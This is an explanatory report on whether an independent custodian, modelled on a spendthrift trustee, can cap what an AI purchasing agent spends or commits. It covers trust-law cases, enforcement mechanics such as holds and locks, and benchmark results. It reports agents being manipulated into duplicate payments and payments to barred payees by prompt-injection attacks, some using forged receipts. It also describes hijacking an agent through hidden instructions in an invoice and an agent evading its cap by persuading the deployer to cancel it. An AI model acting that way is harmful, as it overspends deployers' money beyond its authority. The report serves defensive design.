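# Can an independent custodian cap what an AI agent spends or commits? A test of the spendthrift trustee model

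## What is a spendthrift trust, and what would one for an AI agent be?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which a trustee holds and manages property for the good of a beneficiary. The person who puts the property in is the settlor. A spendthrift trust is for a beneficiary who may be unable to control spending. An independent trustee decides what to pay out, so the beneficiary never controls the fund. The beneficiary's creditors generally cannot reach the money until the trustee has paid it out.

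*Trusts for Creative Spenders* (2026), a Cal State LA guide for donors, describes a typical family in which two parents trust their elder children, Alice and Jim, to manage an inheritance, but do not trust Bill, aged 33. His mother estimates that he would spend a million dollars in three weeks. Alice and Jim receive their shares outright, while a trustee holds Bill's share, about $300,000, until he is 55. The parents choose a family adviser as trustee, with a local bank next in line. For simplicity, suppose there is one parent and the bank is the trustee from the start.

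Say Bill wants a $40,000 car. He can ask the bank for the money, but he cannot demand it. The bank can refuse. It can also pay the dealer directly, which Cal State LA says is often necessary, because a child like Bill would spend the cash on something else. Nor can Bill borrow against the fund. The bank has no duty to repay his loans, so lenders will not take the trust as collateral. Without that rule the rest would be close to useless, since Bill could empty the fund through a lender almost as fast as through withdrawals. (The protection has exceptions in law. In most American states a claim for child support can get through it.)

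### The counterpart for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone. The relevant actions here are buying, paying and agreeing to terms. The deployer is the person or firm that sets the agent to work and whose money is at stake. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, defines an autonomous financial agent as software that runs on large language models, has lasting access to money or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions itself, and needs no human approval for each one. Products on sale now may not meet that definition. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets the company's personal agents shop with a user's card, but the user approves every purchase (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

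Approving every purchase is safe but tedious, and it removes much of the point of having an agent. The trust model suggests an alternative in which the deployer puts money in an account, and a custodian holds the money or the power to release it. The custodian can be a person, firm or program separate from the agent. The agent can only request payments, and the custodian pays those that fit the deployer's limits and refuses the rest.

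The bank in Bill's case both judges his requests and holds his money, but different parties can do these two jobs. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for managing the financial risk of agents, separates authorisation (who can approve a payment) from custody (which component holds and moves the funds). A firm could leave its money at an ordinary bank and give a different company, or a piece of software, the power to approve payments. The agent also does not need money of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls the assumption that it does the first mistake in thinking about agents as corporate spenders.

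The roles do not match exactly. Bill's parent funds the trust and Bill benefits from it. With an agent, the deployer both funds the arrangement and benefits from it, while the agent does not benefit. The agent is like Bill only in that someone has doubts about letting it hold the money.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) offers evidence on whether these doubts are fair. It gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 of 80 payment tasks, with no payment or budget errors. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

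The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary purchasing. The budgets in the published examples are a few cents, each model tried each task once, and the three researchers work for BlockRun, which operates in the market it is measuring and runs the gateway the models used. But these limitations don't easily explain the differences between models. Unlike Bill's parents, who knew their son, a deployer who has not tested its agent does not know which kind it has.

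### A purchasing agent with $5,000 a month

A small firm might use an agent to buy packaging, spare parts and software. The owner does not want to look at every order, but wants to be sure that the agent costs the firm no more than $5,000 a month. That figure is the cap, a limit on the total the agent may spend or commit over a stated period.

"Spend or commit" covers two different things. A payment is money that has left the deployer's control. A commitment is an obligation to pay later, such as a subscription, an order on credit or a cancellation fee. Here is a month in which the agent makes three purchases:

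| Purchase | Paid this month | Still owed at month's end |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, paid by card | $3,800 | $0 |
| Design software, $400 a month for 12 months, no early exit | $400 | $4,400 |
| Spare parts, on 60 days' credit | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $4,200 | $7,400 |

A custodian that watches only the account sees $4,200 go out and concludes that the agent has $800 left. But the agent has cost the firm $11,600, more than twice the cap. When the bill for the parts arrives, the custodian can refuse to pay it, but the firm will still owe the supplier $3,000 if the order was binding. A cap on payments alone would therefore only delay the overspending.

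Even a cap that counts commitments controls only the amount. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about working within a budget but failed 19 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. In one of these failures, it paid twice for the same company filing and still finished at $0.013, under its limit of $0.024. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) makes the same point about company cards: an agent can stay under the card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The owner of the small firm can expect the cap to limit spending in a bad month to $5,000, but not to ensure that the money is well spent.

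### Telling the agent, and stopping it

The easiest way to set the cap is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "spend no more than $5,000 a month." This instructed limit works if the agent follows the rule, keeps an accurate count, and nobody persuades it to make an exception. An enforced limit sits outside the agent, in the account itself or in a program between the agent and the account, and blocks any payment that would exceed it, whatever the agent decides.

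Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, compared the two on a related problem, controlling who an agent may pay. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people wrote 4,371 attacks to try to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money to someone its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed these attacks against 14 models, with the same prompts each time. A program with fixed rules checked each transfer before it went through in half of the set-ups, and the rest had no such check.

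When the rules allowed only some payees, the models paid a barred payee in 140 of 76,842 runs without the outside check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. With the check, 25,370 runs still ended in a successful payment, so it did not get this result by blocking everything.

The failure rate of 140 in 76,842, less than 0.2%, seems to make instructed limits look safer than they are, because the failures came in clusters. Two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of them, and one batch of attacks with forged receipts did a large part of the damage. An attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again, so a low average does little to reassure a firm that faces that trick. Another of Uchibeke's set-ups is more worrying. The rules there allowed no payments, but the model was told to attempt the transfer and that a guard would intercept it. Without a guard, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended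 in a payment, compared with none of 20,109 when the guard was present.

Uchibeke's company makes the kind of check under test, and Uchibeke says that the zero score depends on someone having configured the check correctly. The scores also cover only payees, not monthly totals. A payee can be checked against a list, but enforcing a $5,000 cap requires a record of everything the agent has already spent, so it can fail in more ways.

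It also has to be out of the agent's reach. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, sets out a payment protocol on the principle that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". A separate policy engine runs eight checks on each request the agent sends, including a limit per transaction and an overall budget, and only a request that passes is signed without the owner's review. The agent can ask for a higher limit, but only its human owner can grant one, with a fingerprint or similar proof. Wang acknowledges that the guarantee is void if the agent can access the signing function directly. The record of past spending must also be kept where the agent cannot write to it. For the small firm, even a good custodian cannot cap the agent's spending if the agent also has the company credit card number.

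### Two tests for a cap

The test of the model is whether the limit holds against the agent. The cap passes if the agent cannot get more than $5,000 out of the account, even if it miscounts, misreads its instructions, falls for a swindle or actively looks for a way around the limit.

The other test is whether the limit holds against everyone the agent deals with. Suppose the agent orders $9,000 of parts on credit, and a supplier who doesn't know about the cap ships them. Does the firm owe the $9,000, even though the custodian has released no money?

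A trust can protect Bill's fund more easily than a cap can protect an AI agent's deployer. If Bill signs for a loan, he owes the debt and the lender can't reach the fund. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no debts of its own, so if its promise binds anyone, it binds the deployer, whom the cap is meant to protect. The lender can also learn about Bill's trust before lending by asking him for collateral, while the parts supplier sees an order from a reputable firm and has little reason to ask about a cap.

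In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), the lawyer Andrew Katz asked whether sellers can claim the inflated price from an agent's owner if the agent vastly overpays because of a programming error, or whether they should have noticed that it was acting outside its authority. Wells Fargo is addressing its own liability by telling customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). An outsider who wanted to respect the cap would have trouble learning of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a business which accepts an unregistered agent does not know whether the customer authorised it or how far its authority goes, and proposes registration to fix this.

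A cap could easily pass the test against the agent and fail it against outsiders. It is easy to imagine an account that will never release more than $5,000. But software on the deployer's side cannot by itself get every supplier, lender and subscription service to treat $5,000 as the most the agent can promise.

### Has anyone proposed this?

Searches of the web, the news and research preprints in December 2026 found no proposal for AI agents under the name "spendthrift trustee", though they could have missed a blog post or law review note. The model's components are not new.

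The proposals closest to a spendthrift trust for an AI agent draw on the Roman law of slavery rather than trust law. A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could let him manage a fund, the peculium, and trade with it. People who dealt with the slave could sue the master up to the value of the fund, even over deals the master had forbidden. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a master who had ordered the deal was liable in full. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, credits the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo with proposing to adapt the peculium to robots.

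Katz's article for SCL describes a detailed version in which each registered agent would have a ring-fenced fund backed by an insurer or other financial institution. A register would show who owns the agent, how large the fund is, and what the agent may still have to pay on existing deals. Katz expected the record of outstanding commitments to be the hardest part, because someone would have to update it after every transaction. Registering would limit the owner's liability to the amount of the fund, with exceptions for cases such as fraud. The scheme accounts for commitments and for the interests of outsiders, but it limits what outsiders can collect from the owner and doesn't stop the agent from wasting the fund, which is what worried Bill's parents.

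The nearest recent proposal is the "AI peculium" in Digital Bytes' *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*. It combines a separate account with limits on each transaction and on the total, and requires human authorisation before the agent borrows or pledges assets. Trustees or regulated custodians could approve exceptional actions and suspend the agent in an emergency. This covers most of what a spendthrift trustee does, but these custodians act only in exceptional cases, whereas Bill's bank decides on every payment.

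Other writers also use trust law but give the AI a different role. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) would treat the agent as a regulated trust and its operator as the fiduciary, the party with a legal duty of loyalty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* considers the agent as the trustee. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law’s Beneficiary Problem*, discusses trusts that pay for the upkeep of AI companions.

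Wang's protocol already has the most important protection against the agent, because the agent makes requests and something else signs them. But it lacks an independent party. The policy engine is software that the deployer installs and runs, with no duties of its own and no accountability to anyone else. A trustee is a separate party who owes the beneficiary a legal duty and can be sued for breaching it.

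## What does a spendthrift trust limit in law, and how much of that carries over?

Bill's trust combines two legal devices that popular accounts tend to treat as one. The first is the spendthrift clause, which stops Bill from selling or pledging his right to receive money from the trust and stops his creditors from seizing that right. The second is the trustee's discretion, the bank's power to decide whether, when and how much to pay him. A trust can have either without the other, and only the discretion resembles a spending cap.

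The trust in *Broadway National Bank v. Adams*, an 1882 Massachusetts case, had a spendthrift clause but gave the trustees no discretion over payments. According to Casebriefs' *Broadway Bank v. Adams*, a man left $75,000 in trust for his brother, and the trustees had to pay the brother the net income twice a year. The will put these payments beyond the reach of creditors and barred the brother from signing them away in advance. The brother owed money to the bank, which tried to collect from the trust and lost. As Casebriefs' *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* summarises the rule, a debtor's own property can be used to pay his debts, but the property of someone who makes him a gift cannot.

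The clause did little to control the brother's spending. Suppose the fund earned 4% a year, so that he received $1,500 every six months. He could lose it all at cards on the day it arrived, and six months later the trustees would have to pay him another $1,500. The clause did stop him from selling ten years of payments for a lump sum. That restriction matters a good deal for a person who can borrow, but much less for an AI agent, which can't borrow in its own name.

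### Mrs Eaton's will

*Nichols v. Eaton* (1875) depended on the trustees' discretion. Sarah Eaton left her estate to three trustees and told them to pay the income to her four children for life. If a son went bankrupt, his right to the income ended, and the income went to his wife and children, or back into the fund if he had none. But the will let the trustees continue paying him that income, "without its being obligatory upon them", and let them give any of the children up to half of the capital behind his or her share.

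Her son Amasa failed in business and went bankrupt in 1868. Charles Nichols, who was collecting Amasa's property for his creditors, sued for the income. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nichols, Assignee, v. Eaton et al* records the argument that the trustees' discretion was really a direction to pay, and that everyone knew they would use it in Amasa's favour. There was some evidence for this. Amasa was one of the three trustees, another was his half-brother, and Amasa was said to have received $25,000 from the fund since his bankruptcy.

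The Court ruled against Nichols because the will left Amasa with no right that a court would enforce. His creditors could have taken over such a right. If Amasa had sued for the income himself, the trustees could have replied that his mother's will did not oblige them to pay, and they could give Nichols the same reply. Amasa could keep whatever they had already paid him, since they had paid it voluntarily.

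This reasoning carries over well to AI agents. Someone who hijacks an agent, for example with an invoice that contains hidden instructions, takes the agent's place much as Nichols took Amasa's. The hijacker gets whatever power the agent has over payments, so if the agent can only request them from a custodian, the hijacker can't order them either.

The $25,000 is a reason for caution, though, because the will kept the income from Amasa's creditors but did not keep money from Amasa if his fellow trustees were willing to pay him. The Court accepted his being a trustee because he could not pay himself without the other two. The will's one fixed limit, half of the capital, restrained the trustees rather than the son. A $5,000 cap would likewise limit what the custodian may release in a month, and the custodian would use whatever discretion it has below that figure.

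### The English refusal and the American clause

The Court thought that Mrs Eaton's will was valid even under the stricter English law. English courts would let a settlor end a gift on the recipient's bankruptcy, but would not let a settlor give someone an income for life while barring him from selling it or his creditors from seizing it. The Court quoted Lord Eldon's statement that "the donor cannot take away the incidents of a life-estate."

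English beneficiaries later gained even more power. *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law* (Getzler, 2009) describes *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), in which Daniel Vautier was due to receive East India stock at 25. At 21 he wanted to marry and asked for it early. The court let him have it because he was an adult and nobody else had a claim to it. The resulting rule lets adult beneficiaries who together own the whole trust end it and take the property, whatever the settlor intended.

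England's substitute for the spendthrift clause is the protective trust. It pays an income to a vulnerable beneficiary until he becomes insolvent. His right to the income then ends, and trustees make any later payments at their discretion under a separate trust. This is close to Mrs Eaton's plan. Getzler says protective trusts play a minor role in England today, perhaps because they are complex and need active management. Still, they suggest that trustees' discretion can provide most of the protection of a spendthrift clause without the clause itself.

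The Supreme Court could have stopped there, but it also rejected the English rule. Marquette University Law School credits the case with helping spendthrift trusts become widely accepted. The Court gave two main reasons for rejecting the rule. First, a donor who gets nothing in return should be free to attach conditions to a gift, including conditions that protect the recipient from "his own improvidence". Second, creditors have no cause for complaint, because American states keep wills on public record. A lender can look up the will before lending, so the law treats the lender as knowing that the income is out of reach.

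Not every state agreed. An Illinois opinion in the Caselaw Access Project cites decisions from Rhode Island, Alabama and Missouri for the English rule, and names Pennsylvania and Massachusetts on the other side. The best-known critic was the American lawyer John Chipman Gray. In a preface partly reprinted by the bookseller Blackwell's, Gray recalled writing of his "surprise" at *Nichols v. Eaton*, and added, "Surprise was an inadequate word." In his book, *Restraints on the Alienation of Property*, he credits the older system with industrial and commercial prosperity, and fears that "amiable altruistic sentiment" will fail against the facts of nature. Nichols's lawyers had already raised the basic objection before the Court, that a debtor should not enjoy wealth his creditors cannot touch.

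Gray lost this argument in America, but his side would be strong against a deployer who tried to use a spendthrift clause, because the Court's reasons hardly apply there. The small firm is not making a gift when it funds its purchasing account, since it gets packaging and spare parts in return. A supplier also can't look up the $5,000 cap in a public office. The registers that Katz and others have proposed for AI agents would help with this, but the firm's purchases would still not be gifts.

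### What a modern trust leaves open

The main American text today is the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that states can adopt and amend. Thirty-six states have adopted it, according to Jotwell, an online law journal. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 502. Spendthrift provision* is one state's version of the basic rule. A spendthrift clause is valid only if it blocks both voluntary and involuntary transfers, so a settlor cannot let Bill sell his interest while keeping his creditors away from it. Including the words "spendthrift trust" in the trust document is enough to block both kinds of transfer.

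The Colorado Bar Association's *Creditor Claims; Spendthrift; and Discretionary Trusts* (2019) reproduces this part of the Code with its official comments, which show that the protection generally ends when Bill receives the money. If the bank transfers $2,000 to his current account, he can waste it and his creditors can pursue it. An agent's custodian should pay suppliers itself instead of topping up a balance that the agent controls, for the same reason that Bill's bank may pay the car dealer directly.

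Creditors can reach payments that a trustee must make more easily than payments that it may choose to make. Under section 506, if the trustee holds back a compulsory payment for longer than a reasonable time, creditors can take it while it is still in the trust. Otherwise a beneficiary could keep money from creditors by leaving it with a friendly trustee indefinitely. The section does not apply to discretionary payments.

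The Supreme Court's opinion describes an older Kentucky case in which a will told the executors to pay $25 a month to support a man named Robert Pope. While he was away in the Rocky Mountains, nine months of payments built up, and his creditors sued for the $225. The Kentucky court refused them. The creditors might have a better argument under section 506, though Pope's absence could make the delay reasonable.

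Pope was owed his $25 allowance every month, and it accumulated if he did not collect it. An AI agent's cap should not accumulate, because nine months without purchases would then let the small firm's agent spend $50,000 in the tenth. The agent should have no claim to the unused part of its cap, just as Amasa had no claim to his old income.

A spendthrift trust also doesn't prevent debt. A lender who can't reach the fund can still try to collect from Bill whenever the bank pays him. The clause alone doesn't forbid the bank from paying the lender at Bill's request, though the bank can refuse and Bill can withdraw the request for future payments. A trustee who granted every such request would undo most of the protection.

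Some creditors can also collect despite the clause. Section 503 makes exceptions for a child, spouse or former spouse with a court order for support, for anyone with a court judgment for services that protected Bill's interest in the trust, and for claims by the state or federal government where a statute allows them. These creditors can get a court order to collect from the trust's payments to Bill. The Restatements of Trusts, influential summaries of the common law, add people who supply necessities, but the Code leaves them out. Its drafters also decided against an exception for people whom the beneficiary has wrongfully injured. States can change the list, and *Spendthrift Trust Clauses and Kansas Divorces* notes that Kansas left out sections 503 and 504 altogether.

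Section 504 covers discretionary payments and gives stronger protection against creditors than the clause does. An ordinary creditor cannot force the bank to make a discretionary payment, even if the bank is abusing its discretion. The exception is again for family support. If the bank has misused its power, a court can order it to pay a child or a current or former spouse, but no more than it should have paid.

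The bank's power over Bill has limits, because he can complain if the bank abuses it. The Maine Legislature's *§814. Discretionary powers; tax savings* requires a trustee to use its discretion in good faith and in line with the trust's terms and purposes, even if the trust document calls that discretion "absolute," "sole" or "uncontrolled". The document cannot remove this basic duty, according to comments on the Code circulated by the Colorado Bar Association (2017). But a court will not overrule the bank merely because the court would have been more generous. According to a later Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, it is settled that courts do not interfere with trustees' discretion while the trustees act "bona fide". Bill will probably lose in court if the bank refuses him a car because he has already wrecked two, but he has a case if it refuses because the trust officer dislikes him.

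### The parts compared

| Part of the trust | For Bill | For an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate title | The bank holds the fund | The custodian holds the deployer's money | Yes, if the custodian takes the money |
| Discretion | The bank decides what to pay | The custodian grants or refuses requests, up to the cap | Yes |
| Trustee's duty | Bill can enforce it | The deployer can enforce it | Yes, with a different enforcer |
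| Spendthrift clause | Bill can't sell his interest, and most creditors can't seize it | The agent has no interest to sell and no creditors | No |
| Exceptions for special creditors | Family support, some government claims and a few others get through | The deployer's creditors don't need an exception | No |
| Rule against shielding one's own assets | It doesn't affect Bill, because his parent supplied the money | It applies to the deployer, who supplied the money | Yes, against the deployer |
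| Money already paid out | Bill can waste it | The agent can waste any balance it controls | Yes, as a gap |
| Debts | Bill owes what he borrows | The deployer owes what the agent validly commits | No, and the deployer is worse off than Bill's parent |

### Where the comparison breaks

An AI agent has no debts of its own, and current law gives it no property, so a spendthrift clause in its account would have no effect. The agent can still misuse the deployer's property, and the way to prevent that is to limit the agent's powers over the deployer's accounts.

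Section 505 largely prevents a deployer from using the clause by naming itself as the beneficiary. People who put their own money into a trust for their own benefit cannot use it to protect that money from their creditors, whether or not the document contains a spendthrift clause. According to the Colorado Bar Association's commentary, this rule applies even without a fraudulent transfer. An honest reason for the trust, such as controlling a purchasing agent, does not exempt the deployer.

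Suppose the small firm puts $60,000 in trust, enough for a year at $5,000 a month, and a supplier wins a court judgment against it for $9,000. If the owner has kept the power to cancel the trust and take back the money, as most owners would want to, the firm's creditors can reach the whole $60,000. If the owner has given up that power, the supplier can still reach up to the maximum the trustee could pay to the firm or for its benefit. The supplier may not need the trust, because it can collect from the firm's other accounts.

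A few states let settlors protect money they have set aside for themselves, and the Code's comments name Alaska and Delaware. Even there, the trust would protect only the $60,000, and the firm would still owe the supplier $9,000.

The rule would matter less if someone else put up the money. A foundation could fund a purchasing agent for a small clinic through a genuine spendthrift trust and, in principle, keep the fund away from the clinic's creditors, as Bill's parent did with Bill's. The trust would protect the foundation's gift, but the clinic would still owe whatever its agent had validly promised.

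The two arrangements also differ in enforcement, because Bill can take the bank to court but an AI agent cannot sue its custodian. Classically, every trust must have identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce it. In the article on AI companions, Crawford argues that this rule was meant to ensure that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a unified theory of human flourishing.

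Trusts for pets, for cryopreserved remains and, most likely, for the upkeep of AI companions can operate without such a beneficiary. Crawford warns that the wider move from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes concentrates power in trustees. The proposed remedies for purpose trusts are stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources a trust can tie up.

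A custodian whose only beneficiary was an AI agent would have the same problem, but worse. The agent could not complain about a bad decision, and under section 504 ordinary creditors could not force a discretionary payment either. But a purchasing agent does not need to be the beneficiary. The firm's money is at stake, so the custodian should owe its duty to the firm, under a trust or an ordinary contract.

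This arrangement is better than Bill's trust in one respect. Bill has a strong reason to sue if the bank pays him too little but not much reason to sue if it pays him too much, and the parent who wanted the limit is dead by the time he inherits. A deployer wants the limit and can enforce it, so it is more likely than Bill to sue over an overpayment.

That right is of little use to a deployer who never hears about the overpayment. Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, points to the spread of "silent trusts", which limit what beneficiaries know, and of other arrangements that reduce oversight by courts. A custodian that reported only a monthly total would create a similar problem. The small firm might see that its agent spent $4,900 but never learn that the agent paid for the same parts twice. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trust document cannot waive all of the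 trustee's duties to keep beneficiaries informed, and a contract with a custodian should include a comparable right to see each payment.

The difference that most weakens the trust analogy concerns debts. As Getzler explains, a trustee and a beneficiary are generally not each other's agents. If the bank signs a contract for the trust, the bank is personally liable and can recover the cost from the fund if the contract was proper. It cannot make Bill personally liable, and Bill's own borrowing does not make the bank liable. A deployer has no such separation from its AI agent, because it uses the agent to deal with outsiders on its behalf.

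The law of agency determines when an agent's promise binds its deployer, but trust law suggests one way to reduce the problem, which is to have the custodian place the orders. If the firm's custodian signed every order in its own name, it would know about each commitment before it was made, and the supplier would be dealing with the party that controls the cap. However, the custodian would have to accept liability for the orders and would presumably charge for it. The agent could still make promises elsewhere unless it could contact suppliers only through the custodian.

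### What a deployer can keep

A deployer can still use three parts of the trust: separate title, discretion, and the trustee's duty. A trustee owes that duty to the beneficiary, who in Bill's case is the spender, so the custodian has to owe it to someone else.

A trustee's discretion allows it to do more than enforce a cap. Bill's bank can refuse to buy a $40,000 car that it thinks is a bad idea, even though the fund holds $300,000. A program that only compares each request with the remaining balance would approve the car. Software also has no legal duties, so the duty in section 814 must fall on a person or company behind the program, whom the firm could hold responsible if the program was set up to favour a particular seller.

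None of this binds the deployer in the way that Bill's trust binds Bill, because the deployer is both the settlor and the only beneficiary. Under the rule in *Saunders v. Vautier*, it could end an English trust of this kind whenever it liked. In America it could get the same result by making the trust revocable. For most firms this is an advantage, since they may need the money for something else. But it also means that an agent could escape the cap by persuading the deployer to cancel it, without having to get past the custodian.

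Under section 507, a trustee's own creditors cannot take trust property, even if the trustee goes bankrupt. This benefit of separate title has little to do with spendthrifts. According to the comments, it is the most significant feature of Anglo-American trust law in comparison with the devices available in civil law countries. If the firm's custodian failed while holding $60,000 in trust, the money would still be available to the firm.

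A payment company that holds a customer's balance is not necessarily a trustee. Under the Restatement's test, as set out in the Colorado Bar Association's commentary, that depends on what the parties intended. The arrangement is a trust if they meant the custodian to keep the money as a separate fund for the firm, and a debt if they meant the custodian to use the money freely and owe the firm the same amount. If it is a debt, the firm would have to claim its $60,000 alongside the custodian's other creditors. The firm can avoid this risk by leaving the money in its own bank account and giving the custodian only the power to approve payments. It would lose the separate title, but the cap would still hold against the agent as long as the bank released nothing without the custodian's approval.

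## How does a custodian enforce a spending cap?

Suppose the small firm keeps its money in its own bank account and tells the bank to release nothing without the custodian's approval. The custodian is a program run by an outside company, and the cap is $5,000 a month. Halfway through the month, the agent has spent $2,600, and the custodian has approved another $400 payment that has not yet gone through. The agent now wants to buy $1,200 of cardboard boxes.

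The agent sends the custodian a request that gives the supplier, the purpose and the amount. The custodian checks the supplier against a list, the purpose against the kinds of purchase the firm allows, and the amount against the cap. If all three fit, the custodian places a hold of $1,200. A hold is an amount set aside from the cap for a payment that is approved but not settled. The custodian then releases a credential, such as a one-time card number, that works only for this supplier and only up to this amount. If one size of box is out of stock and the supplier charges $1,150, the custodian records $1,150 as spent and frees the other $50. If the supplier cancels the order, the custodian cancels the card number and frees the whole hold.

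| | Spent | Held | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $2,600 | $400 | $2,000 |
| After the hold | $2,600 | $1,600 | $800 |
| After the supplier charges $1,150 | $3,750 | $400 | $850 |

The custodian approves an amount x only if spent + held + x ≤ cap. It can approve the boxes because $2,600 + $400 + $1,200 = $4,200, which is under the $5,000 cap.

The x in this rule should be the most the payment could cost, which may be more than the quoted price. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a method for proving that an agent stays within fixed limits, covers payment providers that let a charge run slightly over its limit. The program must then record the limit plus that tolerance. With a 5% tolerance, the hold for the boxes would be $1,260. (A year's subscription would also need its later instalments in x, and the custodian can include those only if it knows about them.)

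A custodian has to protect the payment credential as carefully as it limits the sum. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a design from their company, ChainIT, in which a credential works once and expires within seconds or minutes. The system computes a short code from the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details, and ties the credential to that code. Just before the payment goes out, the component that deals with the bank recomputes the code from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the supplier's account number since the approval, the codes differ and the payment stops. Wang's protocol reads the amount from the payment instruction rather than relying on what the agent declares, which prevents an agent from getting approval for $40 and submitting $4,000.

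### Two requests at once

Blackburn and colleagues work through a case in which a procurement agent at Acme may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. Late in the month, with $5,000 of the monthly limit left, two $4,000 requests arrive at the same moment. The ledger processes them one at a time. It places a hold for one, which leaves $1,000, and refuses the other. ChainIT invented this case as an illustration and has not published it as a test result.

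Without holds, each check would add $4,000 to the $20,000 already spent, get $24,000 and approve the request. Acme would pay both and finish at $28,000, $3,000 over its limit, even though neither check contained a mistake. Ten such requests would bring the total to $60,000.

Requests can exceed the cap even when they don't arrive together. A card payment can take days to settle, so a custodian that counts only settled payments would not see Monday's $4,000 on Tuesday. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype with a daily limit of this kind. The prototype adds the new amount to the payments that have already settled that day and compares the total with the budget, so it leaves out any payment still in progress. Its simulated payments finish in about half a second, but a real card payment would stay out of the total for much longer.

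The custodian must check the cap and place the hold in one indivisible step, with no other request processed in between, as Wang's protocol does. If these are separate steps, both requests could pass the check before either hold is in place. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed software layer for running agents, also has a quick preliminary check that rejects requests that obviously can't fit under the cap. This check can save time, but it can't enforce the cap because it sets nothing aside.

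Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested agents that shared a budget for calls to AI models. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they read and updated the budget without a lock, and in none of 30 when they used a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 budget overruns from public bug reports and found this kind of race in 11 entries of the wider catalogue. The catalogue can't show how common the problem is, because it consists of reported failures.

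A four-line counter was enough to keep a single agent making one call at a time within budget in all 30 runs. But even a lone purchasing agent may send several requests in parallel, so the small firm should still insist on a lock.

### When the custodian can free a hold

Freeing a hold because nothing has happened for an hour is unsafe, since the payment may still complete. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget for two paid actions, one each for workers A and B. B uses its own. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program treats A as crashed and returns A's share to the pool. B spends that share too. Then A's original payment completes, making three paid actions on a budget for two.

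If a payment request times out, the custodian should use a reference number to ask the bank what happened to the payment, and keep the hold until it has proof that the payment succeeded or failed. Blackburn and colleagues treat a timeout as an unknown state that the system must resolve before retrying. Wang's protocol never frees a hold once a signed payment has gone out, because the agent could still submit it. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum for an unclear outcome unless it has a better measurement.

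This caution has a price. If the bank's reply about the boxes gets lost, the firm's agent has only $800 to use until somebody finds out what happened, even if the supplier never charged anything. Zhu and Wang let the custodian write off a hold that it can never resolve, so that the money counts as gone and nobody can spend it again. They also give an identity that the books must always satisfy:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

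"In transit" is money moving between agents, "quarantined" is money in a payment whose outcome is unknown, and "committed" here means paid. After the boxes, the small firm has $850 available, $400 reserved and $3,750 paid, which adds up to $5,000. If the parts add up to more than the cap, the custodian has created spending power by mistake.

Holds can also be much too large. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what the model calls actually cost, because the price of a call is unknown until it ends. A better estimator reduced the median hold to about twice the cost. Purchasing agents should have less trouble setting holds, because goods such as boxes have a quoted price.

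### The limit a firm sets and the maximum it gets

A custodian can apply its rule perfectly and still allow far more than the owner had in mind, if the owner picked the wrong kind of limit. Here is what several plausible settings allow:

| Setting | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $500 per payment, no total | No maximum |
| $250 per calendar day | $7,750 in a 31-day month, and $500 within minutes around midnight |
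| $5,000 per calendar month | $5,000 in a month, but $10,000 within minutes at the turn of the month |
| $5,000 in any 31 days | $5,000 in any calendar month |
| Three agents with $5,000 a month each, on one account | $15,000 a month |
| $500 balance that refills whenever it runs low | Everything in the account that refills it |

A limit per payment reduces the damage from a single mistake, but an agent can get past it by splitting a $2,000 order into four payments, so the custodian also has to limit total spending. The prototype by Uddin and colleagues does both, allowing at most 10 per request and 100 per day.

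Spending can double around midnight because a calendar limit resets all at once. The agent can spend a full day's allowance at 11:58 p.m. and another at 12:02 a.m. A rolling limit avoids this by counting back from the moment of each request. But a 30-day rolling limit of $5,000 would let the agent spend the full amount on both 1 March and 31 March, so a firm that budgets by the month needs a 31-day limit.

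Wang's protocol uses rolling windows for its daily and weekly limits but a calendar month for its monthly one. A weekly limit of $1,500 would stop the $10,000 burst at the end of the month, but it would also block the small firm's $3,800 packaging order. A rolling limit does not control how quickly the agent spends within the window. Wang notes that an agent allowed to pay only during certain hours can still spend its whole remaining daily budget seconds after those hours begin.

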